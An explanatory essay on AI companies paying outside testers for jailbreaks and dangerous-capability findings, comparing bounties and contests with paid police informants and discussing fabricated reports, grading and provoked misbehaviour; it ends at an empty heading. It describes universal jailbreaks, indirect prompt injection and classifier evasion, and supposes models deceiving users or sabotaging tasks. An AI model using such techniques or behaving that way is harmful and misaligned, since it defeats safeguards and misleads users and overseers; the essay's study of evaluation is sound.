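# Risks of paying outsiders to find dangerous AI capabilities and jailbreaks

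## How AI companies pay outsiders, and why informants are a useful comparison

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pay outsiders to make those models misbehave, so that they can find weaknesses before someone with bad intentions does. They offer rewards for particular findings, contest prizes, and fees for testers' time. Police forces and intelligence services have done something similar for centuries, giving money or leniency to people who can tell them about crimes. Some of these informants have lied, provoked the crimes they reported, worked for the other side as well, or helped to keep a crime going because it brought them an income. AI companies have been buying this sort of information for only a few years, so the longer history of informants is a reasonable place to look for what might go wrong.

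### What the companies buy

Some of what an AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT can do would be useful to a person planning serious harm. Its developer therefore uses safeguards, including training, filters, monitoring and access limits, to stop it from giving dangerous help. One common filter is a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss harmful ones, and the developer can choose which mistake to prefer. Anthropic set the classifiers that detect hacking requests to its Claude Fable 5 model to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

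A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are there to prevent. Many jailbreaks are trivial. OpenAI (2026), for example, said it would not pay for jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat facts that anyone could find with a search engine. Companies pay most for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a universal jailbreak gives an attacker a better chance of getting help with all of them. In practice, under the rules in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024), a jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

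A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help cause serious harm, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Paying for proof of a dangerous capability is different from paying for a jailbreak, which only shows that someone can get past a model's safeguards. A tester may get past every filter on a weak model and find nothing an attacker could use, and a much stronger model may have a dangerous capability behind safeguards that nobody has yet beaten. Both kinds of finding matter to the extent that they reveal uplift, which is how much more a model helps a would-be attacker than the tools and information already available.

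A successful jailbreak gives the tester a technique for getting past the safeguards and the harmful content it produces. A company can retrain a classifier so that the technique stops working, but it cannot take back content that the tester has already read or saved.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. AI companies have employees who do this, and they also pay outside testers a bounty, a prize or a contract fee to look for jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. A bounty is a contingent payment, which means the tester gets it only for a qualifying finding, however much time or effort the search took.

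### A bounty from application to fix

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which pays for biological jailbreaks, is a good example of the process. OpenAI opened applications in April 2026 and accepted people on a rolling basis until late June. Applicants gave their name, affiliation and experience. The programme was for researchers with a background in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the main companies' schemes. Those OpenAI accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal what they see or find, and then got access to a testing platform.

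OpenAI set five biology questions that the model should refuse, and the tester had to find one prompt that would get all five answered. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering the company's automatic moderation. The only model in scope was GPT-5.5 inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's application for programmers. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had set ten questions in a bounty on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. That bounty also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several different prompts, which is easier than using one. The 2026 rules dropped that second prize. Both years' rules allowed smaller awards for partial wins, at OpenAI's discretion.

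Most attempts to earn a jailbreak bounty fail. Anthropic ran an early bounty on a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden queries, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. A later challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a case study by HackerOne, whose platform hosts many such programmes. Four teams shared $55,000. One found a universal jailbreak, one found a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two passed all eight levels using several separate jailbreaks. The prize money averaged about $162 per participant, but nearly all participants received nothing.

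A tester who thinks an attempt has worked submits it with enough detail for the company to repeat it. The judges then run the prompt again, which quickly shows whether the jailbreak still works. They also have to decide whether the answers are good enough to count, which takes judgement. Anthropic accepted a jailbreak as universal only if the model gave a detailed answer to every query, so somebody had to decide how much detail was enough. The "borderline" award in the later challenge suggests that a fixed exam does not remove this difficulty.

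The GPT-5.5 programme offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak. After paying for a jailbreak, a company has to try to fix it, which is easier if the public does not yet have the system. Anthropic (2025) invited testers to attack updated classifiers before releasing them, so that its engineers could first fix the weaknesses the testers found. If a model has already been released, people can keep using the jailbreak while engineers work on a fix. Anthropic also acknowledges that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. A software company that buys a report of a coding error can usually expect to correct the error, whereas an AI company may pay for a jailbreak and find that it can only make the technique harder to use.

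### Programmes and prices in late 2026

Prices for universal jailbreaks have risen. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended later that month, leaving GPT-5.6 as the target. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. Its current maximum is $35,000, according to the forum post, for new techniques that get detailed answers to a predetermined set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities, but it announced no price for them.

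Public programmes mostly don't pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, targets failures such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent, a program that takes actions on the user's behalf. A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people who have them to its private campaigns. OpenAI announced the programme without listing prices. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a news aggregator's summary, gives a maximum of $7,500, but that figure deserves some caution. Actual payments look much smaller. According to the forum post, six reports had earned rewards, and the recent average was $250, which was also the minimum.

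Google pays for flaws in its AI products but also excludes jailbreaks. It considers a reward programme the wrong tool for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives a lower maximum, apparently because it leaves out bonuses. Anthropic's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks too. As of May 2026, the company asked people with jailbreaks to write to a separate email address. A stranger with a serious jailbreak therefore has few places to sell it, unless one of the private programmes admits them.

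Contests are more open. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online platform called the Arena, where people compete for prize money by tricking AI models into breaking their rules. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that its largest competition ran until early November, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attacked AI agents by indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an agent will encounter during a task, such as a web page. The public Arena has about 15,000 members, and the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

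Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes work on models without their usual safeguards. Other outside experts work on ordinary contracts and get their fee whether or not they find anything. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI paid invited specialists a salary to look for harmful behaviour, according to a 2023 report on bounties for AI safety by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Companies seldom publish what they pay.

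| Programme | What it pays for | Highest known price | Who can enter | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, data leaks, account abuse; no jailbreaks | $7,500 (unconfirmed) | Public | Briefly |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | $35,000 | Applicants and invited testers | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |
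| Google AI rewards | Security and abuse flaws; no jailbreaks | $30,000 | Public | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Gray Swan Arena, autumn 2026 | Indirect prompt injection | $300,000 prize pool | Public | Kahn |
| Contract red teams | Time and expertise | No public rate | Testers the company selects | None |

Ordinary security flaws can earn more than any of these jailbreak bounties. OpenAI raised its rewards for such flaws in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). An exceptional critical flaw in its software can now earn a base bounty of $100,000, and bonuses can raise the total to $172,000, more than three times what OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak.

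### The paid informant

An informant is an outsider who gives the police or an intelligence service information in return for money or leniency, which usually means lighter charges or a shorter sentence. The handler is the officer who recruits, instructs and pays the informant. Handlers also have to judge how far to believe what they hear, which can be awkward because they may need the informant to be right in order to make arrests and get promoted.

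Governments buy this information on a large scale. In a 2016 audit, the US Justice Department's Inspector General counted more than 18,000 active confidential sources at the Drug Enforcement Administration between October 2010 and September 2015. Over 9,000 of them were paid a total of about $237 million. The average was roughly $26,000 each over the five years, close to what OpenAI offered in 2025 for one universal jailbreak. In a 2019 audit, the same office found that the FBI paid informants an average of about $42 million a year.

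Four problems with informants are common enough to have names. Fabrication is when an informant invents or exaggerates information because they need something to sell. Entrapment, in the loose sense, is provoking a crime that the suspect would not otherwise have committed. Dual loyalty is when an informant also serves someone else, whether a criminal group, a rival agency or a private interest. Cultivating the crime is keeping an offence going, or letting it grow, because the informant's income depends on having something to report.

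### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Paying outside testers resembles paying informants in two ways. First, the buyer cannot see the whole search. A handler is not present when an informant hears about a robbery. An AI company sees more, because it can record every message a tester sends to its own system, but it cannot see what the tester tried on a rival's model, which discoveries the tester kept back, or who else has heard about them. Second, the seller earns money by delivering bad news. An informant who reports that a neighbourhood is quiet has little to sell, and a bounty hunter who concludes that the safeguards work gets nothing. Both therefore have a reason to find trouble and to describe it as serious.

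How closely paid outsiders resemble informants depends on how the company pays them. A bounty is more like a reward poster, since the company publishes a price and the people who respond may never speak to it again. A contract tester who works with the same company for years, takes instructions from the same staff and sees unreleased models is much more like a registered informant with a handler.

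There are also large differences between the two cases, and some of them favour the AI companies. An engineer can check a reported jailbreak by running the prompt again, but a detective cannot replay a confession that an informant claims to have heard in a prison cell. This makes a jailbreak much harder to invent than a confession. Rerunning the prompt helps less with dangerous capabilities, because a repeatable answer about a pathogen may still be wrong, or may add nothing to what a library already holds.

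An informant's lie can put an innocent person in prison, and courts have built up rules about informants largely for that reason. A bad report to an AI company does much milder harm, such as wasting money and engineers' time or leading the company to block harmless requests. The tester is reporting on a product, not on a person who has rights and can be ruined. Testers are also hired to provoke models into bad answers, whereas provoking a person into a crime may be an injustice.

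AI companies are in a worse position than those who pay informants in one respect. An informant usually describes a crime that exists whether or not anyone reports it, but a tester's successful attempt may create a working technique and a harmful answer that didn't exist before. At least one person outside the company then has both.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities judged bounties for AI safety worth trying, at roughly $50,000 to $500,000 a programme, but doubted that they would keep doing more good than harm as models became more capable. Its reasoning was that successful tests of a stronger model produce more dangerous material, so an accident or a leak would do more harm. The early benefits were also modest. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. One researcher felt that none of the submissions had taught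 the company's researchers anything valuable, mainly because of mistakes in the contest's design.

Rethink Priorities' interviewees disagreed about the danger of bounties. Hjalmar Wijk, who tested models for dangerous capabilities at ARC Evals, worried that bounty hunters would share techniques that others could then use. Alex Rice, the chief technology officer of HackerOne, answered that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find the same weaknesses anyway, and that a bounty makes it more likely that a well-meaning person finds them first. Their disagreement is largely about rediscovery, the independent discovery of the same flaw by someone else. Paying for a jailbreak that attackers would soon have found on their own does little harm and gives the developer time to fix it. But if attackers would have needed years to find it, the bounty may have created the risk it was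 meant to reduce.

The 2023 report was more hopeful about incentives than the history of informants would suggest. It listed freedom from bias as an advantage of bounties, because a salaried tester may hesitate to embarrass an employer or colleague, while a bounty hunter does not have that reason to hold back. That is a fair point about contract work, but someone paid only for findings is biased towards reporting them, a problem police forces have long dealt with. Rethink Priorities recommended that organisers review the danger every year and stop if it became too great, which it thought possible but unlikely. It preferred a public bounty run by an independent body, with prizes of up to $1 million for showing that a model had crossed a defined threshold of dangerous capability. None of the programmes in the table works that way.

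## False and inflated findings

### Informants who invent

In the eighteenth century, the British Parliament paid cash to people whose evidence convicted a criminal, and some people invented crimes to collect the money. In 1754 the authorities hanged Joshua Kidden for a highway robbery that a gang had invented. One member planted a coin on Kidden, another seized him, and a third, Mary Jones, claimed that he had robbed her and identified the coin as hers. The gang made £140 per case, according to *The Snitch System* (2005), a survey from the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University's law school.

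The modern equivalent is the jailhouse informant, a prisoner who testifies, usually in return for leniency, that another inmate confessed to a crime. Leslie Vernon White, a career criminal in Los Angeles, made up confessions by other inmates in dozens of cases. He telephoned police and prosecutors from jail, sometimes posing as an officer, and got them to tell him details that only the culprit should have known. He also got jail staff to move him close to the defendant so that the jail's records would support his story. After White demonstrated this on television in 1989, a Los Angeles grand jury interviewed 120 witnesses and 25 jailhouse informants and found that the system encouraged unreliable testimony, as Mecikalski, Street and colleagues (2025) recount in *Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses*.

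A false report of a confession can include accurate details about the crime. Mecikalski and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis by Neuschatz and others of 22 rape trials in which DNA later cleared the convicted person. Jailhouse informants had testified for the prosecution 33 times, and nearly all reported a confession. They gave an average of 4.5 details about the crime, and about two-thirds were correct. Among the testimonies with correct details, one in seven included something the public could not have known. These lies all came from trials that ended in conviction, so they were probably more convincing than the average lie. Still, a juror who took detail as a sign of truth would have got these cases wrong.

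### Counts without a denominator

By March 2015, jailhouse informants were involved in 119 of the 1,567 cases (8%) in the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of American convictions later overturned because of innocence. The share was 15% in murder cases and 23% in death-penalty cases, according to Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Research Elevates Concerns over Snitch Testimony* (2015). *The Snitch System* gives a much higher figure, attributing 51 of the first 111 death-row exonerations since the 1970s (45.9%) at least partly to "snitches", ahead of mistaken eyewitnesses at 25.2%.

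The two figures differ largely because they count different people. The Center on Wrongful Convictions counted every witness with an incentive to lie, including some of the actual killers, who accused someone else to save themselves. Mecikalski and colleagues wrongly repeat the 45.9% as if it referred only to jailhouse informants. Counts of jailhouse informants alone also differ. The Innocence Project, which uses DNA to reopen old convictions, found them in one in five of its first 367 DNA exonerations. Heath, Stein and colleagues, in *Sometimes the Snitch Recants*, found them in 15% of the first 375, which are almost the same cases. The broadest measure is perjury or false accusation of any kind, which contributed to 72% of the exonerations in the Registry's 2024 report, according to MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site.

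These figures don't measure how often informants lie, because nobody has counted how many informants testified in total. If jailhouse informants had testified in 1,000 American trials over the period, the 119 known wrongful convictions would be about 12% of those trials, but if they had testified in 100,000, the share would be about 0.1%. The true number of wrongful convictions is also unknown, because most wrongly convicted people have no DNA to test and no lawyer looking for it. Mecikalski and colleagues think the counts are probably too low for that reason. The higher share in death-penalty cases may arise because prosecutors rely on informants more when the crime is serious and the evidence thin, or because lawyers look harder for lies when a client faces execution.

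### Experiments on rewarded accusations

In an experiment, unlike in the court records, researchers can know who is telling the truth. *Snitching, Lies and Computer Crashes* (Swanner, Beike and Cole, 2010) describes one such experiment. The researchers paired each participant with a confederate, a person secretly working for them, for a computer exercise. The computer then appeared to crash and lose its data. The confederate either admitted or denied causing the crash, and the researchers asked the participant to sign a statement that the confederate had admitted it. Some participants had an incentive to report an admission. They also heard that whoever had caused the problem would have to come back for a second session.

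In data from 129 participants, the incentive made people more likely to sign a statement that the confederate had confessed when the confederate had denied it, but no more likely when the confession was real, according to the University of Arkansas' *Research Shows an Incentive to Snitch Produces False Information*. Swanner and Beike found the same pattern in a second study that year, in which the informant had some allegiance to the suspect.

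Later experiments asked people what they would do, which is weaker evidence than watching them do it. In a 2017 study by Robertson and Winkelman, summarised by Mecikalski and colleagues, participants imagined that they were in prison and that detectives wanted evidence against a fellow inmate. If the inmate had confessed to them, 94% were willing to testify. Without a confession, 7% were willing to lie for the smallest reward, a reduced penalty, rising to 20% for full immunity and financial support.

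Jenkins, Le Grand and colleagues (2023), in *A Snitching Enterprise*, used a similar story and found that 27% of 99 people would give false testimony after up to four rising offers. This design could not separate the effect of a bigger reward from the effect of being asked repeatedly, so in a second experiment they made each of 289 people a single offer, chosen at random. Of these, 17% agreed to lie, and those offered the largest reward were more likely to agree than those offered the smallest. The participants were ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake, so the percentages may be far from those for real prisoners. But in all of these experiments some people would make a false accusation for a reward, and in most of them a larger reward persuaded more people.

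Bounties attract false findings, but they also produce real ones that would not otherwise exist. Witnesses in the experiments needed no effort to learn the truth, so nearly all who knew it were willing to share it. Finding a universal jailbreak, by contrast, can take weeks of skilled work that many people would not do for free. Whether a bounty is worth running depends on how easily the company can tell real findings from false ones.

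Police officers are not good at telling true confessions from false ones. Kassin, a psychologist, recorded ten prisoners confessing to their own crimes and to crimes they had not committed. Students and police officers then judged the recordings, and their overall accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than chance. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officers were more confident than the students but no more accurate. Knowing that a witness has been promised a reward doesn't help much either. In most studies, telling mock jurors about the reward did not change their verdicts, although Maeder and Pica (2014) found fewer guilty verdicts.

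### The arithmetic of a false claim

A simple formula shows when it pays to send in a false report. Let q be the chance that the company accepts it, R the reward and c the cost of writing it. Let D be a deposit, which the sender loses if the company rejects the report. On average the false report earns qR, always costs c, and loses D with probability 1 − q. Sending it is profitable when

qR − c − (1 − q)D > 0.

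Suppose the reward is $25,000, the company wrongly accepts one false report in a hundred, and each report costs $20 to write. With no deposit, the sender makes an average profit of $250 − $20 = $230 per false report, or $23,000 per hundred. A deposit of about $232, forfeited when a report is rejected, removes that profit because the sender loses it 99 times in a hundred, an average of about $230 per report.

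Without a deposit, sending false reports that cost $20 each loses money only if the company accepts fewer than one in 1,250. Few human judges are that reliable. Bounties survived for years without deposits mainly because a convincing false report took a lot of work, which discouraged senders as a deposit would. If writing one took $500 worth of the sender's time, the same gamble would lose $250 on average. AI has largely removed the need for that work.

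The formula assumes that people know their chances, and many do not. A beginner may wrongly believe that an AI model has found a serious flaw and that the company is 10% likely to pay. Deterring that person would take a deposit of about $2,756, because the deposit has to outweigh the chance they think they have. A deposit also burdens honest testers, particularly where rewards are small. OpenAI's public safety programme has recently paid an average of $250, and few people would risk $232 to earn that.

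### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, in everything from cars to games consoles. The project used to pay $500 for a minor security flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. About one report in six turned out to be a real flaw, Stenberg said in a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30. To find one real flaw, a small team that had once read about six reports now had to read three to five times as many.

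A report from May 2025 shows why the bad ones took so long to reject. The sender claimed to have found a new attack on the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a demonstration, setup instructions and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Like White's stories about his fellow prisoners, it had the kind of detail that an honest report would have. But the debugger output was fake, and the curl function named in the report did not exist. Stenberg said he wasted "far too much time" on it.

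The team tried several ways to keep such reports out. It asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. It banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice in which the project blamed the bounty for tempting people to invent flaws, which overloaded the team.

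Money may not have been the main cause. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. At the talk, an audience member described a project that had never paid for reports but had still seen them rise by 600%. Some people want credit for a discovery, and others believe what the AI tells them, so removing the cash does not reduce R to zero. A few days of data cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that the fall in c did more damage than the size of the prize. When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. It soon decided the move was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (curl, 2026).

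GitHub's bug bounty programme also received a flood of AI-generated reports, after which the company split it into a public scheme and a private one in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). AI companies already had a similar arrangement for jailbreaks, offering the largest rewards in programmes that admit only selected people.

Rejecting every report written with AI would no longer make sense, because AI now finds real flaws in large numbers. Stenberg has used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs in curl that compilers, code analysers, human audits and years of other testing had missed. The tools detect, for example, comments that describe code wrongly and mistaken assumptions in curl about another program's output. But even a strong model produces false alarms. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post, reports that in 2026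 Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model under a scheme called Project Glasswing. curl's team reviewed five of the resulting findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Of the others, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. That is a better rate than the public reports had reached, but someone who knew curl well still had to check all five.

### Checking a dangerous answer

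Fabrication should be rare in the private bounties, because an AI company can rerun a submitted prompt and has its own record of what the model wrote on its testing platform. Inflation is a bigger problem, because a model's real answer can look dangerous but be wrong.

A language model can write detailed, confident instructions containing a mistake that would make them fail. Spotting the mistake requires knowledge of the subject, which may be how to make a biological weapon. Few people have that knowledge, and a company has good reason to be careful about whom it gives a collection of these answers. Nobody can responsibly test the instructions by following them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić et al., 2025) found that jailbreaking itself often made models' answers less accurate, though the loss varied greatly from one jailbreak to another.

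To make grading more consistent, experts write a rubric in advance that lists the points a good answer should contain. Graders compare the model's answer with this list instead of working out the science again. This is quicker and fairer than asking each grader for an overall impression, and it exposes fewer people to the most sensitive knowledge. But the rubric is partly an answer key for making a weapon, so the company has to guard it too.

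Rubrics also tend to reward detail. An answer that gets nine of ten steps right may score 90% but be useless if the wrong step is essential. The false testimonies in the rape trials were roughly similar, since most of the details were correct but the important part was made up. Experts can reduce the problem by marking some points as essential and failing any answer that gets one of them wrong. To do this, they need to know which mistakes an attacker could correct without help, and they may disagree.

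The right details in an answer may also have come from the tester. White got his facts from the police and then presented them as a prisoner's confession. A tester with a biology degree can, without meaning to cheat, put so much knowledge into a prompt that the model does little more than return it in better order, and the answer will still score well against the rubric. Graders therefore need to read the prompt as well as the answer and check what the answer adds.

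How much factual errors in a model's answers matter depends on what the company wants to learn. If it wants to know whether a classifier can be beaten, a wrong answer on a forbidden subject is still useful evidence, because the classifier should have blocked it and a more capable model behind the same classifier might answer correctly. If the company wants evidence of a dangerous capability, a wrong answer provides very little, however alarming it looks. Bounties for universal jailbreaks mainly test classifiers, so some factual errors are acceptable. But a result with such errors is misleading if someone later cites it as proof that a model can help build a weapon.

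*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that companies could use AI models to grade submissions against fixed criteria, which would save money, let them accept entries from the public, and mean fewer people read dangerous material. The risk is that AI graders will accept more bad submissions just as AI writing tools make them easier to produce. Suppose an AI grader wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred, and its mistakes on different answers are independent. Someone who submits 100 different bad answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting entries per person would help, as would having a human check accepted answers before any money is paid. The human would have far fewer answers to read than without an AI grader.

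### Findings that work only some of the time

AI models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a genuine jailbreak may fail when the company tries it. A tester can also send a prompt many times, get one bad answer by luck and submit only that one. OpenAI's half-the-time rule for agent hijacking and leaks of private data is one way to deal with this.

A threshold like this removes most flukes. If judges ran an attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 10% would pass only about once in 600 tests. But ten runs are too few to judge borderline cases reliably. An attack that worked exactly half the time should qualify, yet it would fail the test 38% of the time. More runs would better separate attacks that work slightly more than half the time from those that work slightly less, and for a short prompt they cost very little.

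The forum post objects that 50% is far too high, because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt. The arithmetic supports this, at least where attackers can keep trying. If a jailbreak fails 98 times in 100 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it 150 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who hijacks agents doesn't need to repeat the attack on the same person, because malicious text that works on 1% of agents will hijack about 100 of them if 10,000 read it.

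One reply to the objection is that repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice and close the account, which makes a 2% jailbreak less useful than the calculation implies. Another is that an attacker who gets one detailed answer after many failures has to know whether it is correct, which is difficult for the same reasons it is difficult for graders. Both replies are weak if the attacker uses many accounts and knows enough science to recognise a good answer.

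OpenAI's rules are less strict than the objection implies. Its announcement does not apply the 50% figure to every kind of finding. The forum post itself quotes a rule that accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their effects are serious, as long as the researcher shows that the result was not a fluke. Requiring the researcher to show this seems sensible. If a single unrepeatable success were enough, a failed rerun would no longer count against the sender, and false claims would be much easier to make. If q rose from 1% to 5% as a result, the average profit on a $20 false report for a $25,000 reward would rise from $230 to $1,230.

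A better rule would require testers to report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. If a tester succeeds three times in 200 attempts, the company can decide whether a 1.5% failure rate is tolerable for the harm in question. If the number of attempts is unknown, three successes could reflect almost any failure rate. The 119 exonerations are hard to interpret for the same reason, since the courts have never had a total to compare them with. A company that runs its own testing platform can count every attempt, including those a tester might leave out of a report.

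## Misbehaviour that the tester provoked

### Entrapment in law

An informant who has no crime to report, and does not want to make one up, can persuade somebody to commit one. The crime is then real, and the evidence is often excellent because the police were watching from the start.

American courts have two tests for whether this counts as entrapment. Federal courts use the subjective test, which depends on whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. California and some other states use the objective test, which depends on whether the inducement would have led an ordinary law-abiding person to commit it. A career drug dealer who agrees to a sale only because an agent offers an absurd price would probably lose under the subjective test but might win under the objective one.

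The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) shows how the subjective test works. Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines containing nude photographs of boys in 1984, when this was legal. Within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by post, and postal inspectors found Jacobson's name on the bookshop's mailing list. For more than two years, two government agencies wrote to him as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Some letters contained questionnaires about his sexual interests, and others presented censorship as an attack on freedom. The pen pal's letters copied whatever interests Jacobson expressed. In 1987 the agencies sent him two offers of illegal material, and he ordered from both. Inspectors arrested him after delivering the second order. In his house they found the 1984 magazines and the government's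 mailings, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material.

A jury convicted Jacobson, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice White wrote that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jacobson was disposed to commit the crime before agents first approached him. Jacobson was clearly willing by 1987, but agents had by then been sending him letters for 26 months, and the government could not show that he would have been willing without them.

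The majority did not object to stings in general. White wrote that an agent may offer to buy or sell drugs and arrest anyone who accepts, because a person who accepts readily was probably disposed to do it anyway. If the agents had simply offered Jacobson the material and he had promptly ordered it, his defence would probably have failed. Justice O'Connor, who dissented, thought this was more or less what had happened. Jacobson had received two offers, accepted both and said each time that he might order more. She considered the questionnaires a sensible precaution, since an offer made without them might have shocked an uninterested person or reached a child. She also worried that the ruling would let a corrupt official, for example, claim that an agent's description of the money had created the wish to take it.

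In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) collected 580 American terrorism prosecutions brought after September 2001, of which 317 involved an informant. They checked those 317 for twenty indicators of possible entrapment. The indicators were widespread, and cases about a specific plot to carry out an attack had significantly more of them than other cases.

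They also estimated that about 9% of all jihadi prosecutions had probably stopped a genuine threat, compared with 5% of those with an informant, so the rate without an informant must have been higher than 9%. This doesn't prove that informants created the weaker cases, because investigators may have sent informants mainly to people about whom they had little other evidence. The indicators don't prove entrapment either, since some came from allegations. Deciding which threats were genuine also takes judgement. A database of prosecutions leaves out everyone who turned an informant down, so if informants tempted 400 people and two agreed, only those two could appear in it.

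*Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019), which draws on 37 interviews, reports that the entrapment defence has nearly always failed in these cases. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) found some partial successes, including hung juries, unexpectedly light sentences, and charges that prosecutors dropped to avoid losing a retrial. The many failures are weak evidence that informants did not provoke the crimes, because a jury may be unwilling to free someone who agreed to plant a bomb, whoever suggested it first.

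### Testing safeguards and testing tendencies

AI companies pay testers to provoke their models, and for some purposes this is right. If a company wants to know whether its safeguards will stop a determined attacker, a failure counts even when the tester provoked it, because attackers will provoke the model too. If testers push less hard than attackers would, the safeguards will look better than they are.

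*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could estimate the effort an attacker would need to get each harmful answer. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the company records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. The testers should be more skilled on average than the novice attackers they stand in for, with similar resources and good incentives. If the safeguards would have banned a tester's account, the company lets the tester continue but adds the time an attacker would need to get around the ban.

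OpenAI used an even stronger provocation before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), OpenAI gave the models extra training to make them as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate a rough upper limit on the harm that attackers could do with them. This was a fair test because anyone, including an attacker, can download open-weight models and train them further.

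Provocation can ruin the result if the company wants to know what the model tends to do unprovoked, such as whether it deceives users, sabotages work or cheats on tasks. If a tester spends an hour building a story in which lying is the obvious next step and the model then lies, it may only be continuing the story. The tester has shown that the model can lie, which was already known, but has learned little about whether it will lie to a customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

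A company can deal with this problem more easily than a court can. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose that the entrapment defence should depend on how likely the defendant was, realistically, to offend without the government's prompting. Nobody can directly observe what Jacobson would have done without the letters, because he received them. But a company can rerun a model from the same state without the prompting and count how often it still misbehaves.

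### One bad run in 200

Even without any provocation, a tester can make a rare behaviour look typical by choosing which runs to submit. Suppose a model sabotages a certain task in 0.5% of runs, or one in 200. If a tester runs the task 400 times, the probability of seeing sabotage at least once is

1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 87%.

If a model sabotages its task in one run out of 200, a tester who runs it 400 times will see sabotage twice on average. The tester then submits one of those two runs for the prize, and the judge reads a disturbing record of sabotage without seeing the roughly 398 runs in which the model did its job.

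A large contest will turn up much rarer behaviour. If 600 teams each run a task 400 times, they make 240,000 runs in total. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 91% chance of appearing at least once. This can be useful if the company wants to find rare failures, but a single example does not show how rare the failure is.

Rerunning the submitted prompt only partly solves the problem, because testers choose among prompts as well as runs. A tester might try 400 different prompts and find one that makes the model deceive the user 80% of the time. The company reruns that prompt, sees deception at about the same rate, and concludes that the finding is solid. But if the model never deceived anyone on the other 399 prompts, the average rate across all 400 is 0.2%. A count of attempts therefore has to include the prompts the tester discarded.

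### The Kaggle contest

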